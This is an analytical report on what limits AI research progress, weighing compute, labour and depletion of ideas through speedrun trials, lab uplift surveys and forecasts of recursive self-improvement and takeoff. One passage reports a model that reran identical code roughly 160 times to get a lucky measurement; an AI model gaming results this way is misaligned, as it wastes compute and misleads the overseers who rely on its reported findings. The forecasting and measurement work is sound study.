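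If people with 1,000 chip-hours found far more improvements than people with 10, compute would be the limit on this task. If the groups did equally well, the limit would be labour or the depletion of ideas. Repeating the trial a year later, with equally able people starting from the new record, would help to tell those two apart, because gains should be smaller the second time if ideas are running out.

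The same design works with agents and can vary labour and compute separately. Four groups of runs could cover every combination of few or many agents with few or many total chip-hours. Ten runs per group at up to $10,000 each would cost at most $400,000, and Prime Intellect has already done more than 40 runs. If extra agents helped only when they had extra chips, compute and labour would be strong complements. If extra chips helped and extra agents didn't, compute would be the bottleneck. If neither helped, people or a stronger model should continue the work, to test whether only the original agents had run out of ideas.

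In the most important test, which only AI companies can run, a lab would randomise how much compute each of its teams gets. This would need no extra chips, but it would delay some valuable projects, and the results would be hard to compare because each team works on something different.

Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Researchers could run each of a series of speedrun recipes at several scales. If the recipes kept their ranking and most of their advantage, small experiments would be a good substitute for large ones, and the near-frontier version of the compute bottleneck would look weak. If the ranking changed, labs would need large tests to know what works.

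The cost rises in proportion to scale. Assuming that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, one run costs:

| Operations | Cost per run | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | $140 | An individual |
| 10^22 | $14,000 | A university group |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | A well-funded institute or company |
| 10^26 | $140 million | A few frontier labs |

Ho and Whitfill accept that very few organisations could test whether results transfer to frontier scale. A cheaper series of experiments up to 10^24 FLOP would still show whether predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated. They also want experiments on how much progress comes from data, which Patel and Han have since begun at small scale.

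### Does a small contest stand for frontier research?

Some speedrun ideas have been useful in much larger training runs. The optimiser Muon, which cut the record time by 21% in October 2024, later helped to train Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy credits the speedrun with many of the improvements in nanochat, a project that matched the original GPT-2 for about $73. That training run took three hours on eight chips, more than 100 times as long as the speedrun record that stood two months later.

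Agents' contributions may carry over less well. The speedrun's maintainer described the changes in METR's test as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve at narrow skills, such as optimising research benchmarks, without gaining the broad capabilities that other valuable work requires. They also consider that AI might get much better at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others, which would leave the slow kinds as the bottleneck. Despite Mythos 5.2's strong result on the restricted speedrun, METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

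Cunningham and Shetty suggest that frontier pretraining may be especially hard for agents because learning whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. Improvements to prompts and supporting software are much quicker to test. The speedrun is a form of pretraining with fast feedback, so agents probably perform better on it than they would in a frontier lab's pretraining team.

The speedrun's fixed task makes it good at detecting depletion, but also means that contestants never need to run near-frontier experiments, so the speedrun can't detect a shortage of them. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore have a severe compute bottleneck even if contestants spend little on chips, and only the transfer tests or a trial inside a lab could show whether one exists.

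## Surveys and measurements inside AI labs

No AI company seems to have published a trial that gives its teams random amounts of compute or labour. Companies do publish figures on how much AI helps their staff, which they call "uplift". People use that word for at least four quantities:

- the speed at which someone finishes a given coding task
- the value of everything a person produces
- a lab's total research effort, which depends on compute as well as labour
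- the rate of software progress

An uplift usually shrinks at each step down this list, so staff can code several times faster while software progress speeds up only a little.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code and the other half planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the same work takes 25 hours, so the researcher is 1.6 times as fast overall. The researcher might then fill the spare 15 hours with coding that was never worth doing by hand, such as building dashboards. This new week's work would have taken 100 hours without AI. If asked how many times as long it would have taken, the researcher could honestly answer "2.5", although the only extra value comes from the added coding.

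In the research equation, the gain in value is what counts as extra labour. If AI makes every researcher's output four times as valuable, experiment compute stays the same, and labour has a weight of one-third, research effort rises by a factor of:

**4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59**

Other assumptions about labour's weight and about σ, the elasticity of substitution, give different results:

| Labour uplift | Weight 1/3, σ = 1 | Weight 0.55, σ = 1 | Weight 1/3, σ = 0.5 |
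|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 2.14 | 1.33 |
| 40 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 1.48 |

The weight of 0.55 is a guess from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

Working in parallel can shrink the gain further. If λ is 0.5, a 1.59-fold rise in research effort makes software progress only 1.26 times as fast. This loss should be smaller when AI speeds up the same people than when it acts like extra staff, who get in each other's way. Redwood Research therefore values a fourfold speed-up of everyone at a company much more than a fourfold increase in headcount. Someone who reports being "four times as productive" could mean either.

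Overall AI progress speeds up less than software progress because some of it comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms. On that assumption, if labour has a one-third weight in software progress, a fourfold labour uplift makes overall AI progress about 1.4 times as fast.

### Two trials with open-source developers

The best evidence on speed comes from randomised trials, although none of the published ones took place inside a frontier lab. METR ran the first between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%) (METR, 2026). On average, the developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, believing it saved them roughly a fifth of their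 time.

That result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour on projects they had chosen, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to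 say how long a task had taken.

As AI gets better, it becomes harder to find people who will work without it. This is one reason researchers have turned to surveys, despite their weaknesses.

### What technical workers report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. It asked one question about speed and three about value, such as how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording.

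If people spend part of the time they save on less important work, we would expect a gap between speed and value. The differences between answers to the three value questions are harder to explain, because METR designed two of the questions to produce nearly the same answer, but the answers differed more than that.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. AI was slowing down participants in METR's first trial that month. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the trial doesn't prove that the survey answers are wrong. But trial participants badly misjudged AI's effect on tasks they had just done, and survey respondents had to look back a year.

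METR has other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Its own staff, who know the earlier results, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents put the value at 10 times or more in at least two answers. METR could look at public work from two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so the sample may overrepresent people who are keen on AI.

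METR also asked people how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median was 29%. That suggests the tools are beneficial, but METR considers it weak evidence. Most of the value of an employee's extra output goes to the employer, so employees may be willing to give up less than the tools are worth.

### Anthropic's fourfold figure

The most widely discussed figure comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety and capabilities. It put the average productivity uplift among Anthropic's technical staff at about 4 times, compared with no AI at all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published later in 2026, describes a March poll of 130 research staff in which the median answer was 4 times as much output. The question specified projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should reduce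 the effect of extra work, such as dashboards, that they did only because they had AI. The two figures probably come from the same poll, so they don't confirm each other. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower.

A fourfold uplift sounds like a fourfold speed-up in AI progress, but Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than 2 times, because promising ideas also need compute for tests at scale. It added that a doubling of overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40 times. With a constant elasticity e, this means:

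**40^e = 2, so e ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3**

By Anthropic's estimate, the fourfold uplift made progress about 1.3 times as fast. If a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, the elasticity of software progress to labour is a little higher, about 0.25. Both elasticities fall within the lowest range of labour shares estimated earlier from OpenAI's 2024 budget, 13% to 28%. Anthropic's estimate is valuable evidence that compute matters more than labour because it comes from inside a frontier lab, but Anthropic has not published the calculation behind it.

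Redwood Research disputes both the size of the uplift and its effect on progress. It guesses that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making all its staff about 1.55 times as fast, well below 4 times. But it also expects a given uplift to produce more progress, so that overall progress doubles at an uplift of about 5.3 times rather than 40. These differences largely cancel out. Under Redwood Research's guess, research effort rises 1.27-fold and overall AI progress is about 1.2 times as fast, close to the 1.3 times implied by Anthropic's figures. The dispute matters more for the future, because the two would draw very different conclusions from a real tenfold uplift.

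Other evidence in the system card also points to a modest effect. In a separate survey of 18 people at Anthropic, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Staff listed weaknesses in research taste, checking its own work, and managing vague, week-long tasks. During one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 extra experiments. Most of them reran identical code to get a lucky measurement, which used compute without producing any new knowledge.

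Several people at Anthropic also claimed early on that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic looked into these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

Cunningham and colleagues convert the fourfold figure into a 9% productivity gain for each point on a scale of AI capability, which is below the 15% required for self-sustaining acceleration in their model.

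By September, Anthropic had released stronger models without reporting a break in the pattern. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as far below the company's human researchers and describes its effect on the speed of research as "in line with current trends".

### Code, decisions and tokens

Records of work by staff and agents don't rely on self-reports, but they have other problems. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

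The number of code changes is also growing quickly outside AI labs. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026. That increase probably overstates how much more valuable programmers have become.

AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error at Anthropic, cutting those errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have spent that much of an engineer's time on it, so counting the fixes as four years of extra research labour would exaggerate the uplift.

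Epoch AI tried to measure effort instead of lines of code by using language models to estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days worked by 41 core contributors included more than 24 hours of this estimated effort, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody can do that much in a day unaided, so AI is saving time on at least some days. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

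Most of these measures concern engineering. Anthropic has also tested how well models choose what to do next, which is closer to research taste. It collected 129 moments from real work when a researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour, and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. In November 2025, it preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model at the time, in 51% of cases. In April 2026, it preferred those of Mythos Preview in 64%.

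Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so the model's 64% success rate does not mean that it had better judgement than they did. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If researchers make a strong choice nine times out of ten, a model with these two success rates would beat them about 24% of the time overall. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than any one model's success rate, and it suggests that a shortage of good judgement may not last.

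OpenAI has published less about its staff and more about its use of AI. As mentioned earlier, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Over the same period, token use by agents across the company rose about 22-fold. OpenAI notes that these figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

The 100-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because the share must have started at 1% or less. The final share matters because those chips are no longer available for experiments, but OpenAI did not publish it. If it were 20% and compute had a weight of two-thirds, running fewer experiments would reduce research effort by 14%, so a fourfold labour uplift would raise effort 1.37-fold instead of 1.59-fold. However, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with autonomously making several improvements that let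 models run more efficiently, which frees some chips for other work.

### Does high uplift with steady progress prove a compute bottleneck?

Staff report that AI has made them several times as productive, but software progress has not become several times as fast. This difference doesn't establish that compute is the bottleneck, though that may be true.

Even a real fourfold uplift would be hard to detect. Suppose it arrives all at once in the depletion scenario described earlier, where labour has a weight of one-third and efficiency normally triples every year. Software progress would speed up 1.59-fold at first, then slow as the easier ideas ran out. Efficiency would rise 4.2-fold in the first year and 3.3-fold in the second. Estimates of the normal rate are so uncertain that nobody outside the lab could distinguish either increase from the usual tripling.

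The uplift also came gradually. In METR's survey, the median estimate of value rose from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026. Even if both figures are right, AI added 0.43 to the yearly growth rate of labour, about half as much as OpenAI's hiring did between 2022 and 2025. With a one-third weight on labour, that adds 0.14 to research effort's yearly growth rate of about 1.15. If r is about 1, efficiency would eventually grow 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold. This forecast does not depend on a compute bottleneck beyond the ordinary need for both labour and compute.

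The effect could also be delayed. Anthropic points out in the system card that Mythos Preview could not have contributed to the research that produced it, when only weaker models were available. If the real uplift is 1.5 times instead of 4, research effort rises by only 14%, so there is no missing acceleration to explain.

Some measures show faster progress. According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. On Anthropic's own index of capability, its models have recently improved 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. But after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. The pace of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether AI labour has sped it up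 or compute has held it back.

To identify the cause, an observer would need to know what else was happening inside the lab:

| Why progress might stay steady despite high reported uplift | What else the lab should see |
|---|---|
| Compute bottleneck | Good experiments wait for chips, and extra chips speed up progress a lot |
| Depletion | Experiments run promptly, but fewer succeed or the gains get smaller |
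| Shortage of human judgement | Code and results wait for review, and extra chips go into poor experiments |
| Delay | Unreleased models improve faster before released ones do |
| Exaggerated uplift | Each researcher completes few additional useful experiments |

The little evidence available on these points is mixed. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, which is a shortage of labour. Its staff also have far more ideas, initiatives and tools than they have capacity to pursue. This counts against an outright lack of ideas, although most of the ideas could be bad. The report doesn't show whether the missing capacity is chips or people's attention.

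### What researchers say limits them

Another way to find out what limits progress is to ask researchers directly. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would increase labour 900-fold, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

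Most of the five named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that compute was already a bottleneck, because there was a backlog of tasks waiting to run. They nevertheless guessed that AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast. With a constant elasticity, that range implies:

**900^0.10 ≈ 2 and 900^0.44 ≈ 20**

A labour weight of one-third would give a 9.7-fold speed-up, near the middle of the interviewees' range. The interviewees estimated how quickly a lab could make several years of normal progress, so their answers should already allow for some depletion. All five agreed to some extent that more labour would help, but their estimates vary too widely to distinguish a severe compute bottleneck from a mild one.

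The interviewees' reasons are more informative than their numbers. They said that small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code, so abundant labour would allow many more of them. Large experiments would gain less, because researchers have usually found the bugs at a smaller scale. One interviewee said that small tests might miss some useful methods, such as training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Another thought that talent was scarcer than compute in fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model and needs much less computation. A single lab may therefore have different bottlenecks in different kinds of research.

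The researchers disagreed most about whether better planning could replace experiments. One argued that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case a lab that picked those more often would gain a lot from the same chips.

These interviews took place before coding agents were common. If the researchers were right about small experiments, agents have since removed much of the coding delay, and compute now limits labs more than it did then.

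Forethought acknowledges that its sample of five people from its own professional networks is small and biased. Answers also depend on where people work. The speedrun contributor who said ideas were the bottleneck was training tiny models, while Lambert's hosts in China mostly complained about chips.

Interviews that ask researchers what they are waiting for are likely to exaggerate compute bottlenecks compared with the depletion of ideas. Researchers inside a lab usually don't pay for chips, so they will want more experiments than the lab can run even if the extra ones are worth little. Depletion is also much harder to notice than a daily queue for chips, because each failed experiment can look like bad luck.

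### A three-part question

The question that Cunningham and colleagues propose for research managers, about progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute and both, avoids the word "bottleneck" and asks directly for the effects that matter. The table adds a lower σ to the answers worked out earlier, along with two further questions that would make the survey more useful. It assumes that λ is 1:

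| Explanation | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Twice both | Twice both, a year later | Ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion, σ = 1 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Depletion, σ = 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Near-frontier experiments as the limit, no depletion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Labour as the limit, with depletion | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 10 |

Labour has a weight of one-third in the first two rows, and β is 1 in every row with depletion. The answers for compute assume that the lab uses it for more experiments rather than larger frontier models, so the question should specify this.

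The first two answers show which input matters more at present. If doubling researchers gives a speed-up of a and doubling compute gives b, labour's weight is roughly log a / (log a + log b). By this formula, the guesses from Whitfill and Wu's critic, mentioned earlier, put labour's weight at Anthropic at about 0.7, whereas Anthropic's own estimate implies an elasticity of only about 0.2. A proper survey could show whether the people who run the research disagree in the same way.

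The original three questions can't detect depletion, because doubling the inputs has the same immediate effect however fast ideas are running out. Asking about the speed of progress a year later would fix this. The questions also reveal little about σ. The answers to the doubling questions differ by only about 5% between a σ of 1 and a σ of 0.5, and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the researchers with the same compute would distinguish the two values better, since the predicted speed-up is 2.2 for a σ of 1 and 1.4 for a σ of 0.5. But no manager has seen such an increase, so answers to this question would be the least reliable.

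METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers instead of individual staff, and carefully defining what they are asked to estimate. It also wants to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they later report. Labs could use the same check to study whether ideas, compute or researchers limit progress. Before a new data centre opens or a large group of researchers joins, managers could write down how much faster they expect progress to be, and the lab could compare their answers with the results a few months later.

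## What each diagnosis implies for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is the pace of AI progress once AI systems do most AI research. One way to measure it is the time between two milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence. In its scenario *AI 2027*, this happened within a single year (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Another way is to estimate how many years of progress at the ordinary pace would happen in one year.

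Full automation does not guarantee a fast takeoff. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on depletion and on how well labour replaces compute.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Whitfill and Wu derive the condition by adding one feedback to the research equation. They suppose that a lab has an AI that can fully replace a human researcher and takes c units of compute to run. Research labour is then

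**L = H + A · K_R / c**

where H is the number of human researchers and K_R is the compute set aside for running AI ones. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so once these far outnumber the people, L grows in proportion to A. With the stock of chips fixed, the research equation becomes

**growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) · F(K, A)^λ**

Progress accelerates if the right-hand side rises as A rises. Depletion pulls it down and the growing workforce pushes it up. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution:

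- **If labour replaces compute easily (σ above 1)**, research effort ends up proportional to labour. Growth is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r is above 1.
- **In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1)**, effort rises only as A^(1−γ), because labour has a weight of 1 − γ. Progress accelerates if (1 − γ) · r is above 1. With a labour weight of one-third, r would have to exceed 3.
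- **If the two are strong complements (σ below 1)**, effort hits a ceiling set by experiment compute. Growth is then proportional to A^(−β), which can rise only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

The OpenAI figures used earlier gave an r of about 0.96, which is just below the threshold in the first case and far below it in the second.

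Software can still progress a lot if the condition fails. Suppose abundant AI labour makes software progress five times as fast before the ceiling prevents any further speed-up. That speed halves once A has risen 16-fold if β is 0.25, or once A has doubled if β is 1. A compute bottleneck rules out endless acceleration from labour alone, but how long the faster progress lasts depends on depletion.

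### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

Davidson objects to the third case. An experiment is itself a computation, so software that is twice as efficient should let a lab run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow together, and neither holds the other back. In the equation, A multiplies both of them:

**F(A · K, A · L) = A · F(K, L)**

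Growth is again proportional to A^(λ−β), so the condition is r above 1 whatever the value of σ.

This helps the case for an explosion less than it seems to, because the same logic applies to the past. If better software was already making experiments cheaper between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's research effort grew faster than its chips and staff did, and a given rise in efficiency took more effort than the earlier estimate assumed:

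**r = 1.1 / (0.67 × (1.3 + 1.1) + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.58**

The original Cobb-Douglas calculation, with compute fixed, put the figure that has to exceed 1 at 0.32. Davidson's version raises it to 0.58.

The objection doesn't apply to Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments. The number of such experiments becomes (A · K)/(A · T), and the two As cancel, so raising A would not let a lab with fixed chips run more of them.

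The lab could avoid this problem by keeping its models at one fixed level of capability and training them with less and less compute. Its chips could then run more and more tests at that level. Eventually it could use the improved methods in one very large training run. How well this works depends on how many of the findings carry over to the larger run. If most of the gains are scale-dependent, as in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, the lab would spend much of its time studying models of the wrong size.

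Most experiment compute is used to train models, whereas AI systems doing research only need compute to run. Training efficiency and running efficiency may improve at different rates. When σ is below 1, the slower one limits progress, so each would have to meet the condition separately. If research shifts towards generating data, experiments may become more like ordinary use of models, which would bring the two rates closer.

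| | Better software adds only researchers | Better software also makes experiments cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ = 1 | r × labour's weight above 1 | r above 1 |
| σ below 1 | Only if ideas get easier to find | r above 1 |

The near-frontier version belongs in the left-hand column unless the lab freezes its frontier.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues look for a condition that outsiders could check without knowing σ. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and multiply three quantities around the feedback loop:

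**r × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit rise in log A) > 1**

They set r to 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They estimate the third quantity by comparing models' scores with their training compute, which gives about 6.5 points per unit of log compute. They also assume that better algorithms raise the score just as extra compute does. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

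Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. If each point raises research effort by 15%, seven points roughly triple it. With r at 1, tripled effort eventually triples efficiency again, and the loop just sustains itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

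To see how close labs are, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers at that point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift:

**4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09**

So each point corresponded to about 9%. Research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold over the same 16 points to meet the threshold.

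Even 9% a point is a high estimate. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it describes people's output, not total research effort. If labour has a one-third weight, effort rises only 1.59-fold, or about 3% a point. The dates also don't quite match, because the fourfold figure comes from the system card for Mythos Preview and the 16 points end at Opus 4.8.

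The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on r, which in turn depends on the disputed growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A). If A grows tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in February 2026, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the 9% would be enough. If A grows only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is 42%. OpenAI's rapid increase in compute for coding agents suggests that research effort may now be growing much more than threefold a year, which would lower r unless efficiency growth has risen too.

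The 6.5 figure could also be wrong. Under the min(A, T) model, the third quantity drops to zero once algorithms (A) exceed training compute (T), which makes the whole product zero no matter how useful AI is to researchers.

Another way to estimate the middle quantity shows how a compute bottleneck would affect it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating a better model as equivalent to running more copies of a worse one. Estimates from 2023 of the trade-off between training compute and running compute imply that one index point multiplies effective AI labour by between e^0.15 and e^0.3, an increase of 16% to 35%. Under the cost-share rule, the effect on research effort is that exponent multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. At the upper estimate, a lab would have to spend about half its research budget this way to reach 15%. At the lower estimate,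 even spending the whole budget this way would not quite reach 15%. If these old estimates still hold, a lab that spends two-thirds of its budget on experiments could not reach 15% either. No lab publishes the actual share.

### Why the return may be rising

The 9% is an average, and the next point may be worth more than the last. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. When a model can do half of a task, a person still has to wait to do the other half. Once the model can do nearly all of the task, the person can run many such tasks at once.

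METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, draws on 11 weeks of work with access to internal data on staffing, training compute and unreleased models. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

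The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the conclusions.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's figures that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If two-thirds of progress comes from software, software progress is then about twice as fast as it would be without AI. At λ = 1, that means AI has doubled research effort. Spread over at least 16 index points, a doubling averages 4% to 5% a point, well below the 15% threshold. But most of the AI-driven increase seems to have come within the past year, so the return on recent points must be higher than the average. Nobody outside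 Anthropic can tell whether that return has passed 15% without the index scores of the models Anthropic used internally.

The doubling is also evidence about σ. If σ is 0.5 and labour has a weight of one-third, extra labour alone can't raise research effort more than 1.5-fold. METR's central estimate is above that ceiling, so if it is right, compute and labour are probably not such strong complements. The lower end of METR's range is still consistent with σ = 0.5, because an overall speed-up of 1.3 times, with the same 80% due to AI, means that software progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. AI may also have made Anthropic's code more efficient, freeing chips for experiments, in which case part of the speed-up came from extra compute.

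*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) emphasises that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over roughly the next year. A lab could go from a twofold to a fourfold speed-up without trouble and still run short of experiments once its labour had grown a thousandfold.

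### How forecasting models treat the limits

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start their simulation with the same 900-fold increase in labour that Forethought's interviewees imagined, so labour is never the limit. They hold compute constant and use the Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, so a shortage of experiments slows progress but never stops it.

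Davidson and Houlden model depletion through r. They start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, then raise it to 4 and lower it to 1.7, using the same kinds of adjustment as Eth and Davidson. They lower it again to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen before the simulation begins. During the simulation, r keeps falling and reaches zero when software hits its physical limits.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the limits of software progress are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 operations, while they assume that training the first AI that can automate research takes 10^28. They then guess how much further software could improve on the brain, for example with better-chosen training data. They describe this as the most uncertain part of the model.

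Their simulations give about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress. These are years of total progress at recent rates, including progress from larger training runs.

Tadepalli pays much more attention to the labour limit. In this model, research consists of many different tasks that can't easily replace one another, and AI can do only some of them. An explosion requires two things. AI must get cheaper to run fast enough to supply a growing workforce, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. Each condition has its own return, which has to exceed 1:

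**efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research input = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07**

**capability return = shrinkage of the human-only share / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input) ≈ 3.45**

Here σ measures how easily research tasks can substitute for one another. The share of work that only people can do can't be observed directly, so Tadepalli infers it from the length of tasks that AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work still left to people. But only about half of the growth in task length came from software.

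Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the model's input ranges are judgements about noisy data. The largest source of uncertainty is the growth of efficiency, which accounts for 45% of it.

The model's only research input is staff, and its omission of experiment compute probably matters more than any of its uncertain inputs. Using OpenAI's combined growth in compute and staff instead lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. Holding compute fixed and giving labour a one-third weight then lowers it to about 0.26, which is too low for an explosion even if AI took over all the remaining human tasks immediately.

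The AI Futures Project's model estimates how much effective compute would produce one of its milestones, an "Automated Coder", which is an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Since August 2026 the project's preferred guide has been coding uplift, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how quickly "uplift minus 1" doubles and extend the trend. After successive doublings, an uplift of 2 would go to 3, then 5, then 9.

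This method treats human labour as the thing to replace, and it works only if the trend in uplift continues. The project does expect slower growth in training compute and human staff to hold progress back, before counting the effect of automation. Its forecasts also give a prominent role to superhuman research taste, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. Better taste is one way round a compute bottleneck because it gets more from each experiment. But researchers in the interviews described earlier disagreed about how far the skill of choosing experiments could improve beyond human level.

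All three models hold chips fixed or take their growth as given. In a working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, which the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in April 2026, AI progress helps pay for more chips. Better AI raises output, some of the extra income is spent on compute, and the compute improves AI further. As Cunningham and colleagues present the result, progress accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1.

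By their own figures, with each index point worth 9%, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loops have to supply the other 0.44. If experiments have a weight of two-thirds in research, the money available for chips has to rise by only about 4% with each index point to do that. A compute bottleneck that stops a software explosion might therefore only delay a broader acceleration. This takeoff would be slower, because factories and power stations take years to build.

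### One model, several diagnoses

Davidson and Houlden's model is simple enough to run by hand, which makes it useful for testing how much the diagnosis matters. Each time software doubles, the next doubling takes longer or shorter by a factor of

**2^(p · (1/r − 1))**

Here r is the return with compute fixed, and p is λ multiplied by labour's weight in research. Software recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all progress, so eight doublings count as one year of total progress. The median limit on software is 11 years of progress away, measured this way.

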